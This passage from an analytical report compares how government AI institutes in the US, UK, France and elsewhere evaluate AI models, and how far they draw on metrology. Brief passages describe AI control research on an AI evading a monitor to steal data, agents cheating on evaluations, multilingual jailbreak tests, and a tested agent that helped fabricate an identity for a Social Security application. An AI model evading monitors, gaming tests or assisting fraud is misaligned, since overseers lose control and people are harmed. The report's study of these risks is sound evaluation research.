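Pairing is harder here than with benchmark questions, because someone who has done the procedure once is no longer a novice. Trials also cost more than benchmarks and take longer, so the model may be out of date before the results appear. But they measure much more directly what a government wants to know about misuse. The November draft is the clearest case of the centre adopting a method that comes almost entirely from outside both weights and measures and machine learning.

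### Withheld data returns

In July 2026 ITL returned to a familiar NIST method with the new AI Technology Evaluation, which NIST (2026) describes as a neutral third party that tests models on data the public can't see. Outside organisations can contribute an original dataset with a task, or submit a model. NIST runs the tests and scores every model the same way.

NIST keeps the data in a closed environment and tests the models there, which protects against train-test overlap better than the arrangement in the 1987 speech tests. NIST also plans to publish a measure of uncertainty with each score, which Pallett's 1987 instructions did not require.

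The programme is still small. It launched with three tests and results from a single model, and NIST hopes to expand it in four phases to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. NIST's *FAQs* list the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos, none of which has much to do with catastrophic risk. NIST warns that results on these tasks may not carry over to new data, so it is claiming only what AI 800-3 calls benchmark accuracy.

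Participation is voluntary, so a developer who expects a bad result can decline to take part. NIST says it wants the finished programme to use "novel, insightful, and/or interesting metrology". The existing part is mainly the common task method with better security and error bars.

### Does CAISI follow the advice?

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, after the draft of AI 800-2 and the release of AI 800-3. The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields and compared it with three American models of the time. Some of the scores were:

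| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software, withheld) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 63% | 46% | No score |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 90% | 87% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% | 93% |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

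Much of this is good practice. CAISI committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It controlled the computing budgets and agent software to keep the comparison fair, and it reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result to check that it had set up the model properly. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 questions were not public, which reduced the risk that the models had trained on them.

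The overall score uses the same ability-and-difficulty formula as above. CAISI took it from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, and put AI models in the place of students. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI states its uncertainties as 95% intervals. DeepSeek V4's 51-point lead over GPT-5.4 mini has an uncertainty of about 54 points if the errors are independent, so CAISI sensibly calls the two models similar.

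CAISI reports no uncertainty intervals for scores on individual benchmarks, although Keller and colleagues criticise this kind of omission. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference between 90% and 91% is about two questions, well within the margin of error. CAISI also highlights the top model on each benchmark, which encourages readers to take small gaps seriously. It estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, using the statistical model. CAISI discloses this in a note, but the estimate depends on the assumption that tasks which are hard for other models are equally hard for DeepSeek.

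CAISI's main finding was that DeepSeek V4 trailed the frontier by "about 8 months", but it gave no interval for this estimate. Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose suggested a lag of about two months, so most of the disagreement comes from deciding what to test. Committing to the benchmarks in advance prevents cherry-picking, but it can't show that they represent "capability". DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one mathematics test but scored less than half as high on hacking. CAISI weighted the five fields equally, and someone who gave most of the weight to mathematics would have found a much smaller lag.

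Training on the test questions can't fully explain the difference either. DeepSeek did badly on the two withheld benchmarks, as one would expect if public questions had leaked into its training data. But it also did badly on the hacking benchmark, which CAISI built from an existing platform and doesn't list as withheld. DeepSeek may be weaker at that kind of work.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had put earlier DeepSeek models behind American ones on both cost and performance. In May, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks it could compare, so the May evaluation doesn't read like an attack on a competitor. It followed NIST's advice closely in running the tests but less closely in reporting them.

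The centre continued to assess Chinese models after the reported halt in June. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June, so the centre must have assessed it after the halt. A page on its successor, GLM-5.3, followed.

### The laboratory and the centre

ITL has been doing this work for much longer. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021) dates the agency's AI evaluations to the late 1960s, because it counts automated fingerprint identification as AI. By 2021 NIST had run hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems. They mostly measured accuracy and robustness, although NIST staff had also measured demographic differences in face recognition.

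ITL has a strict neutrality rule. In its answers to questions about ARIA, a programme for assessing AI's risks and effects, NIST (2024) said that it does not select the systems it tests, test products, or test anything the owner hasn't submitted. CAISI, by contrast, ran DeepSeek V4 on rented cloud processors, and its report doesn't indicate that DeepSeek had asked for a test. A security agency can hardly rely on submissions, since a foreign developer with a dangerous model has little reason to volunteer it. But this leaves CAISI's choice of models open to political influence in a way that ITL's isn't.

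ITL and CAISI also describe their aims differently. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), ITL's first aim is to transform how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems. CAISI's five aims are to spread AI through the American economy, shape the international environment for American AI, track competition with China, support secure deployment and protect American AI from adversaries. They do not include measurement. CAISI's methods also reflect the backgrounds of the software engineers and AI researchers it had been recruiting.

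CAISI has written about AI models that cheat on agent tests, and it built AI tools that search the transcripts for flawed results. It has also studied competitions in which people attack AI models to see how secure they are. AI companies know these problems well, and experience calibrating physical weights would be little help with them.

The division isn't complete. ITL, the older laboratory, has moved well beyond accuracy scores, and its ARIA programme includes red-teaming and field tests. CAISI relied on ITL for its most statistical publication, AI 800-3. NIST says a new consortium it runs has six task groups on different aspects of AI measurement and evaluation. CAISI has also agreed to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI systems when the government buys them. That agreement matters for the deliberate-choice explanation because test results could change purchasing decisions.

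### How much of it is metrology?

| Element | Main source | Where NIST uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainty | Metrology and statistics | AI 800-3, AI Technology Evaluation, CAISI's overall scores |
| Construct validity | Psychological testing | CAISI's open questions |
| Ability and difficulty scores | Psychological testing and statistics | AI 800-3, DeepSeek V4 evaluation |
| Uplift studies | Clinical trials and social science | November 2026 draft |
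| Benchmarks | Machine learning, partly through NIST's own early tests | AI 800-2, DeepSeek V4 evaluation |
| Withheld data | Common task method | AI Technology Evaluation, DeepSeek V4 evaluation |
| Model graders | Machine learning | CAISI's open questions, ITL's "measurement probes" |

Quantifying uncertainty is the practice most likely to be a real inheritance from metrology, but any good statistician would also ask for it. The better evidence is that ITL was working on the problem before CAISI or its predecessor existed. In 2021, one ITL project on "statistical metrology" for search engines used analysis of variance, which divides differences between scores among their causes, and another aimed to get reliable confidence intervals from small amounts of test data. AI 800-3, which ITL co-wrote, applies similar ideas to language models. Inheritance from metrology would produce this kind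 of continuity in staff and methods.

Even ITL has not yet put all its ambitions into practice. In its report on the first ARIA pilot, NIST still listed "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" as work in progress. Calibration laboratories routinely track uncertainty from one step of a measurement to the next, but doing so is much harder in ARIA because it combines very different kinds of data.

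The agenda applies some measurement terms to machine-learning tools. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems* presents "measurement probes" that check reports written by AI research agents by comparing each claim with the source the agent cites. One probe looks for claims that the source doesn't support, and another looks for changes in certainty, such as "suggests" becoming "proves". Each probe is a language model with a strict marking scheme, adapted from the automatic checkers that developers use in training. The probes are useful, but a metrologist would consider them measuring instruments only if their error rates were known.

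The same slides list "citation traceability" among the advantages of testing research agents, but this means only that a reader can follow a claim back to its source, which is not what metrologists mean by traceability. Keller and colleagues don't use the words "traceability" or "measurand", although they do ask evaluators to say precisely what they are measuring. AI 800-3 does this by distinguishing two kinds of accuracy, and in doing so it applies metrology in practice. Nobody at NIST has yet offered an agreed reference to which an AI score could be traced.

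## Do governments that put other bodies in charge set different priorities?

Most governments with an AI safety body did not put it in their metrology institute, yet nearly all of them made evaluation a large part of its work. This is evidence against the view that the emphasis on evaluation comes from agencies like NIST. The host agency seems to matter more for things like the testers' vocabulary, their links with regulators and how much they spend on research into making AI systems safer.

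### Who hosts the work

The Network, the international group of government AI safety institutes, has nine countries and the European Union as members. All nine countries have a national metrology institute, but only the United States chose it to host its AI safety institute. France made its metrology institute one of four partners in its AI safety institute, and the other seven countries gave the work to other bodies.

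| Member | Host | Is the host a metrology institute? | Does one take part? | Main lines of work | Budget, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | NIST | Yes | Yes | Security testing, measurement science, voluntary standards | $10 million a year |
| France | INESIA, a partnership of four public bodies | No | Yes, LNE | Evaluating models, securing advanced models, supporting regulation | – |
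| United Kingdom | Science ministry | No | Not in the institute, but NPL has its own centre | Evaluation, safeguards, control, alignment | £66 million a year |
| Canada | Innovation ministry | No | Its parent body does | Academic and government safety research | C$50 million over five years |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | No | Its parent body does | Guides to evaluation and red-teaming | – |
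| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | No | No leading role | Evaluation, safety research, policy | – |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at a university | No | No leading role | Testing, safe model design, content assurance, governance | S$50 million for the centre from 2022 |
| Australia | Industry ministry | No | No leading role | Evaluation, advice to government, alignment grants | A$29.9 million at launch |
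| Kenya | Information and communications ministry | No | No leading role | AI strategy and policy | – |
| European Union | AI Office of the European Commission | No | The EU has none of its own | Enforcing the AI Act, evaluating general-purpose models | – |

The inheritance explanation fits Australia poorly. The country's National Measurement Institute is a division of the industry ministry, so ministers could have given the AI work to that institute without moving anything between departments. Instead, they set up a new institute in the same ministry.

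Canada and Japan came closer to using their metrology institutes. Canada's National Research Council, which includes the metrology institute, carries out the government's own AI safety projects. Japan's metrology institute belongs to AIST, a large industrial research organisation that is a partner in the Japanese AI Safety Institute. But AI researchers don't necessarily adopt metrologists' methods because they share an employer, so these links are weak evidence that measurement traditions reached the AI work.

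### Britain hired from the AI field

Britain set up a new body to evaluate AI, although it already had a well-funded metrology institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The new body began in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which also pays for much of NPL's work. For 2026–27, DSIT planned to spend £136.6 million on the National Measurement System, the programme behind the country's measurement standards. That is about twice AISI's annual budget.

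AISI's *About* page describes the institute as "like a startup in the government", almost the same phrase CAISI used in recruiting. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. According to DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), they include former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Palantir. The leaders on the *About* page came from AI companies, universities, technology investment and GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and none of these leaders is a metrologist.

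One of those leaders, Jade Leung, gave up her full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the end of September 2026 and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI's close connection with the prime minister's office, which admirers of the British model often mention, depended partly on one person holding both jobs.

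### How much of AISI's agenda is evaluation?

AISI's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, has eleven strands. Six cover areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Two cover measurement methods. The other three cover what AISI calls solutions: safeguards against misuse, control (limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it had the wrong goals) and alignment.

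By that count, 73% of the agenda is about understanding and measuring risks and 27% is about reducing them. The agenda gives no budget or staff numbers by strand, so the money could be split quite differently.

The headings are also misleading in both directions. Three of the cyber strand's nine future objectives are about mitigations, such as working out which organisations most need protection from AI-assisted attacks, and so are two of the eight in the criminal misuse strand. Conversely, the safeguards team spends much of its time trying to break safeguards, and the control team builds simulated company systems to test whether an AI could get round its restrictions. Even so, three of the four future objectives for safeguards are about better defences against attacks and misuse, and most of the alignment objectives aren't tests or measurements either.

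Evaluation therefore dominates the British agenda about as much as the American one, even though no metrology institute was in charge. AISI's explanation of its purpose makes this focus sound more like a deliberate choice. It wants policymakers to know enough about frontier AI to make "well-targeted policy and governance interventions", and it picks risks that governments have a role in addressing. Those aims are a reason to gather information, but AISI's agenda doesn't identify particular decisions that would depend on the results.

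Some of AISI's methods come from safety engineering. To study how people might lose control of an AI system, its staff adapt fault tree analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries. They start with the accident and work backwards to the failures that would have to happen together. If a hypothetical AI had to get past a monitor (a 10% chance) and find a password (5%) to steal data, the chance of both would be 0.5%, provided the failures were independent. An AI system's failures might not be independent, because a model that can fool the monitor may also be good at finding passwords.

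### Uncertainty without metrologists

In its "science of evaluations" strand, AISI makes complaints much like those of Keller and colleagues at CAISI. It thinks the field lacks agreed methods and language, has immature tools and handles uncertainty haphazardly. AISI planned a statistical package for estimating uncertainty from small amounts of data, and was exploring hierarchical Bayesian modelling, which uses results from other models and tasks to improve each estimate.

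Suppose a new model solves three out of four difficult hacking tasks. On its own, that is a score of 75% with an enormous uncertainty. Suppose also that earlier models solved about 40% of such tasks, and that they were similar enough for their record to count as much as ten more tasks, four of them solved. The combined estimate is:

(4 + 3) / (10 + 4) = 50%

This is usually a better guess than 75%, but it will be too low if the new model is a large, sudden improvement, which is what a safety institute most needs to notice.

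AISI published this plan nine months before NIST published AI 800-3, which recommends a closely related technique. AISI is a British institute staffed by AI researchers and social scientists, so the similarity weakens the case that NIST's practice of stating uncertainty comes from metrology. NIST's older work on search engines still shows continuity within NIST, but it doesn't show that AI testers needed to learn about error bars from metrologists.

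Having a measurement agency as host doesn't guarantee more careful reporting. CAISI, which has such a host, gave only a single figure for how far DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the frontier, about eight months. AISI, which doesn't, gave a range of four to seven months when it compared that model and another Chinese one, GLM-5.2, with closed models on cyber tasks. The two results don't contradict each other, because CAISI covered five fields and AISI covered only one.

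AISI's agenda doesn't use the words "measurand" or "traceability", but neither did Keller and colleagues. The agenda discusses calibrating AISI's assessments against how well people do the same tasks, but no chain of references supports that comparison.

### Alignment work and who pays for it

AISI's alignment team works on a problem that measurement can't solve. AISI thinks the gap between what models can do and the available means of making them safe is growing fast. The team thinks no known technical fix will be reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks).

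The team started with honesty, because an honest system could help with the rest of the research without secretly sabotaging it. It looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are mathematical proofs that some claim about the system is true if a process such as training has converged, or settled down. These proofs are useful only if the process has converged, so the team also needs ways to show that it has.

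One method it studies is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge who couldn't answer it alone. Proponents of debate hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that the honest one would need exponentially longer to find the mistake. For a problem of size 50, the dishonest debater might need 50² = 2,500 steps and the honest one 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.

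Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, was lead author on the 2018 paper that proposed debate, and had previously led teams at AI companies. AISI took up debate because of whom it hired, and it is hard to imagine a metrology institute doing the same. This is the clearest example among the ten bodies of staff bringing an agenda with them. The common-source explanation predicts such cases, although people usually apply it to benchmarks.

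AISI also funds alignment research outside government. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the fund awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, an average of about £450,000 each. AISI's *Grants* gives a maximum of £200,000 for its Challenge Fund, which covers AI security more broadly, and lists 20 projects in an earlier programme on risks to society's infrastructure. AISI's grants appear to focus more on solutions than its in-house agenda does. One likely reason is that a university mathematician can work on debate without access to unreleased models or secret information.

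AISI provided only part of the £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a government announcement from February 2026, and other companies, charities and governments also contributed. AISI's share was therefore at most about £21 million, which is less than a third of one year's budget, and probably well below that. The government promised a second round in the announcement, but AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

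The British government supports alignment research, but testing is easier to boast about. In DSIT's (2026) annual report, the department's most senior official summarises AISI's year by mentioning more than 30 tested models, a report on AI trends, access agreements with developers, staff numbers and Inspect, AISI's free software for running evaluations. He doesn't mention alignment. He chose results that a minister can count, as the political convenience explanation would predict.

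### Testing by permission

AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). AISI got its access back after 17 days.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on testing models before release. They suggest that it help build up a British industry of companies that check AI systems, and do more research on subjects such as tracing the actions of AI agents. They advise it not to become a research funder, because that would spread its technical staff too thin. A good argument for funding research is that the US government can interrupt AISI's access to American models much more easily than it could interrupt a grant to a mathematician in Britain.

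Needing companies' permission to test is also a form of what DiMaggio and Powell call coercive pressure. A regulator with the power to demand access would have less need to please the companies.

### NPL gets a centre in 2026

NPL had already worked on AI, including as a founding partner of Britain's AI Standards Hub, but it got a government centre of its own only in January 2026. The contract notice, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), records a payment of £10.5 million excluding tax for the four years from April 2026 to March 2030, which is about £2.6 million a year, or 4% of AISI's budget.

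DSIT awarded the contract without competition, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons" and a lack of reasonable alternatives. The department had concluded that only NPL could do this work, more than two years after setting up AISI without making NPL a partner. It most likely saw two different jobs, with AISI finding out whether the most advanced models were dangerous and NPL developing dependable tests for a much wider range of AI products.

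In its announcement, NPL describes the centre's purpose in commercial terms, saying it should give the UK a "distinct competitive advantage" and help it lead in adopting AI. The Prince of Wales had similar hopes when he opened NPL in 1902. The contract's targets are modest, including at least three research outputs a year.

DSIT asked NPL for new testing tools, research on good practice and performance measures, help for companies with new products, and coordination. NPL's *Centre for AI Measurement official launch*, the programme for an event on 10 November 2026, adds methods for "defining what is being measured" and "quantifying uncertainty". These are a metrologist's first concerns, and they don't appear in DSIT's description. This is some evidence that the host shapes the agenda, but it is weak because DSIT chose a metrology institute and must have expected some metrology.

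NPL also asked outsiders for evidence to help decide which testing problems the centre should tackle first, in a call open until 9 October (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). Crick explains that a buyer needs to know the conditions of a test, the uncertainty in its results and how far they apply to the buyer's own situation. A hospital with older scanners, for example, may not get the accuracy that a developer measured on images from new ones.

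The two British bodies overlap somewhat. NPL's contract gives priority to "highly capable AI systems", which are AISI's main subject, and NPL put an AISI deputy director on a panel at the launch. Only AISI does alignment research, but nobody asked NPL to do any, so we can't tell from this what a metrology institute would have done with AISI's money and freedom.

### France put its metrologists at the table

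The French government opened INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, on 31 January 2025. It brings together the metrology laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and PEReN, a group of government experts on regulating digital services. Two other parts of government lead it, one responsible for defence and national security and the other for business. According to LNE (2025), INESIA's missions are to evaluate the reliability and performance of models, secure advanced models and support regulation.

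LNE says it has specialised in AI metrology for more than 15 years and has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. It describes its role in INESIA as fulfilling its "historical vocation". Its AI testing did begin long before the safety institute, though LNE has an obvious interest in presenting a new job as what it was always meant to do.

The emphasis on evaluation also predates INESIA. In May 2024 LNE and Inria agreed to set up a joint AI evaluation programme. According to LNE's *AI* (2024), they planned to study security risks and ways to evaluate general-purpose models, develop new tests for companies and public bodies, and hold a recurring international campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform. The campaign resembles the common task method, except that it ends with a certificate. NIST avoids endorsing products, whereas LNE routinely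 certifies them.

LNE's metrologists take their own vocabulary more seriously than CAISI does. In a slide presentation, Delaborde, in *IA en métrologie et métrologie pour l’IA* ("AI in metrology and metrology for AI"), goes through the principles of metrology one by one and asks what each would require for AI. Delaborde heads LNE's AI evaluation department. Some of her questions are:

| Principle | What is missing for AI |
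|---|---|
| Units | Which units, and which reference metrics? |
| Calibration | Formal proof or testing? How does one calibrate a simulated test bench? |
| Traceability | Which reference methods, when systems and their uses vary so much? |
| Uncertainty | Which factors affect the result, and in what conditions is the AI supposed to work? |
| Accuracy | Which reference values? |

The question about simulation matters to LNE because LNE tests robots. Simulators let its staff repeat thousands of situations exactly, while physical trials are slower but include real floors, weather and obstacles. If a delivery robot stopped for 98% of simulated pedestrians, LNE would still need physical trials to learn whether the simulator is realistic. AISI and CAISI face the same problem when they test an AI agent on an imitation of a company's network.

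Delaborde says that AI evaluation methods are often considered empirical and subjective, and that they accumulate uncontrolled uncertainties, but she offers few answers. France's metrologists can explain precisely what is missing, but after 15 years of testing they still lack agreed reference methods and values, as NIST does.

Staff also carried LNE's approach into government. Guillaume Avrin ran LNE's AI evaluation department before Delaborde and later became France's national AI coordinator. ActuIA's *Guillaume Avrin* says he set up a partnership with several metrology institutes, including NIST, meant to lead eventually to a shared metrology of AI. He also coordinated METRICS, a European project on robot testing with 17 partners. He left the coordinator's post in 2025 for an AI company.

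His career shows that a measurement laboratory's ideas had a direct way into French AI policy, and that French and American metrologists were working together before either country had a safety institute. France is therefore not an entirely separate test of what a metrology institute does with AI. His appointment doesn't prove that he got LNE its place in INESIA, because a government that already cared about evaluating AI might well have appointed an evaluation expert.

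INESIA doesn't list alignment among its missions, although Inria's researchers are free to work on it. Its link to regulation is more distinctive, because LNE expects its tests to help enforce binding rules, while NIST's testing in the United States is mostly an alternative to them.

### Metrology in a regulation

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers must state the accuracy in the instructions for use. A stated accuracy means little unless people agree on how to measure it, so Article 15(2) requires the European Commission to "encourage, as appropriate" the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with "organisations such as metrology and benchmarking authorities".

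This is a weak duty. The Article names metrology institutes only as examples of organisations the Commission might work with, and gives them no money or powers. It also applies to high-risk uses, not specifically to the most advanced models. Still, it gives metrology the same role as in the grocery shop, where the law forbids selling by a false weight, so someone has to know how to weigh.

The AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, also relies on evaluation. Developers of the most capable models must test them, including by red-teaming, and the Office can run its own evaluations. So governments have less need to choose between evaluation and regulation than it seems from Washington. European legislators chose binding rules and then needed tests to apply them, which doesn't fit the idea that governments favour testing because it lets them avoid rules. South Korea's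 AI law, in force since January 2026, also combines the two by imposing duties on companies and giving the country's safety institute a legal basis.

### The smaller institutes

Singapore and Japan put their AI safety institutes in bodies that have little in common with a metrology institute, yet both institutes began with the kind of work one might expect from NIST. Singapore's is in a university, and its first line of work is testing and evaluation. Japan's is in an agency that promotes information technology, and its first publications in 2024 included guides to evaluation and red-teaming.

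Canada leans more towards academic research. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, runs part of the country's safety institute programme. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that CIFAR funded four Canadian projects as part of Britain's Alignment Project, each with up to $165,000 a year. Australia's institute supports the same fund. In May 2026 it agreed with AISI to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings.

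### What ten linked cases can't show

Government AI institutes seem more likely to support alignment research when they have no metrology institute as host or partner. The British, Canadian and Australian institutes, which have neither, all back the Alignment Project. The American and French bodies, which do have such a host or partner, are not on AISI's list of backers. Perhaps the involvement of metrologists leaves less room for alignment research.

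Chance could easily produce this pattern. If three of the ten members had backed the fund at random, the probability that neither the United States nor France would be among them is:

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 ≈ 47%

Even that calculation treats the three as separate decisions. Britain started the fund and the other two joined it, so they are closer to one decision. The probability that one member chosen at random would be neither the United States nor France is 80%. The two countries also differ from Britain in other ways that could explain their absence from the fund. The American centre has a small budget and a government that dislikes talk of AI safety, and the French one is a partnership of bodies that already had their own programmes.

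Almost every member emphasises evaluation, whatever its host, so there is too little variation to show whether the host affects this priority. The members may have taken the emphasis from the AI industry, found it politically convenient or copied it from one another. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes, including the American one, use AISI's Inspect software, so even similar test procedures in two countries may not be independent evidence.

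A government can emphasize evaluation without putting a metrology institute in charge. Britain had a metrology institute in the same department but left it out, hired from AI companies and universities, and ended up with an agenda that is mostly evaluation. A metrology host could still strengthen that emphasis, but the comparison includes only one such host, which is too few to estimate by how much.

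The ten are also a biased sample. The Network is made up of institutes that test AI and study its safety, so a government that had given the whole job to a licensing authority would have had less reason to join. China isn't a member, and its internet regulator requires companies to complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. A fairer comparison would include governments like China's, and it might show that the Network's members resemble each other partly because of which governments chose to join.

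## Why did the international network of safety institutes rename itself after measurement?

The most likely reason is political. The American government had stopped using the word "safety", and the other members wanted to keep the United States in the group, though no member has said so publicly. The choice of "measurement" is easier to explain, because most of the members' joint work was already about test methods, although they had founded the Network in November 2024 to do much more.

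### From San Francisco to San Diego

The ten members launched the Network in San Francisco, with the United States as its first chair. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical bodies that help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions to address those risks in order to minimize harm". It gives priority to research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

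The first meeting also covered synthetic content, such as AI-generated sexual images of real people and impersonations used for fraud. NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024) lists over $11 million that governments, charities and an industry-backed fund promised for research on such content. About a third was to come from USAID, the American aid agency, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. The members also agreed that AI risk assessments should have six qualities, including being transparent, reproducible and useful for action.

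In December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, published on 9 December, attributes the new name to the group's "evolving priorities" and the need for evaluation to keep pace with the technology. It argues that public trust will help people adopt AI, which will bring jobs and growth. The announcement uses the word "safety" only when giving the network's old name and never uses the word "risk".

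Other accounts add little. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reports that a draft document called the change a "re-focus". *National status report of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2026) records that the members agreed on the new name in San Diego, but gives no reason and still calls the group the "AISI international network".

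| Aim in November 2024 | After the renaming |
|---|---|
| Research on risks and capabilities | Research on how to measure capabilities |
| Joint tests and common test practices | Kept, and now the main work |
| Shared ways of interpreting test results | Outside the scope of the July 2026 guidance |
| Including countries at all levels of development | Mostly advice to test in several languages and cultures |
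| Suggesting solutions that reduce risks | Missing from the announcement |

The announcement doesn't withdraw the mission statement, so the missing aims may survive on paper.

### Three joint tests

Before the renaming, the network's members had published three joint tests. American, British and Singaporean staff led the first, which tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the three teams ran the same public benchmarks on the model and compared their scores.

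On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model scored 96.4% in the American team's test and 89.9% in the Singaporean team's. The teams shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much they let the model write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The British team gave the model basic instructions and got a score of 73.3 ± 0.4. The American team spent more time on its prompt, had the model reason step by step, and got 82.7 ± 0.3. Metrologists often send one object to several laboratories in turn to see whether the results agree within their stated uncertainties. These two results differ by 9.4 points, more than 20 times either uncertainty. The stated uncertainties seem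 to cover only the chance variation in which questions are in the benchmark, which mattered far less here than the prompt.

The next test, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), covered ten languages, including English and Telugu. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. The safeguards were slightly weaker in the other languages than in English, though generally within 10 to 15% of the English results, and weakest against jailbreaks. In some languages, including Malay and Cantonese, a model would give a warning and then supply part of the harmful instructions. These findings are tentative because only a few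 people checked the answers in most languages.

The third test, published in July 2025, covered AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that two agents in the fraud and leaks part attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. One agent behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases and the other in about 23%. In the earlier language test, some pass rates had reached 99%.

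The low figures don't all represent dangerous behaviour, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or, on some tasks, couldn't use the tools. With 156 tasks, sampling error alone is about 8 points either way. The AI models that served as judges disagreed with human markers in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. Some agents also identified the situation as artificial. One complied with a request to invent an identity and apply for a Social Security number, then advised using "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

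The United States took no part in the language and agent tests, but it hadn't left the Network. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists it as attending the July 2025 meeting in Vancouver.

### One list, two descriptions

In February 2026 the members published a list of eight points of agreement and five open questions. The agreed points, set out in the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, are mostly good scientific practice. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check transcripts for mistakes, and include estimates of uncertainty. They should also write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.

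One of the open questions is whether evaluations should use "risk models", theories of how the thing being measured could lead to real-world harm. Fifteen months earlier, the same governments had founded the Network partly to understand such risks. The members had reason to leave the question open, since many tests on public benchmarks aren't meant to measure risk. But without a risk model, an evaluator who finds that an AI model has improved at chemistry may be unable to tell a minister whether the improvement matters.

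The British and American descriptions of this list have little in common. The British one is about trust, confident adoption and shared understanding across borders, and doesn't mention NIST. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) presents CAISI's membership as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, such as the draft of AI 800-2, NIST's advice on running benchmarks. It credits CAISI with founding the Network in 2024, when the centre was still the US AI Safety Institute, but leaves out the Network's old name.

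CAISI promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and for approaches that reflect "gold-standard measurement science". Measurement science is an old NIST term, but "gold-standard" probably comes from the White House, because Trump signed an executive order called *Restoring Gold Standard Science* in May 2025. CAISI therefore presents the same technical advice as both neutral science and a national asset. It can be both, since American companies benefit if other countries test AI by methods Americans helped write, even if the methods are sound.

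### Keeping questions back

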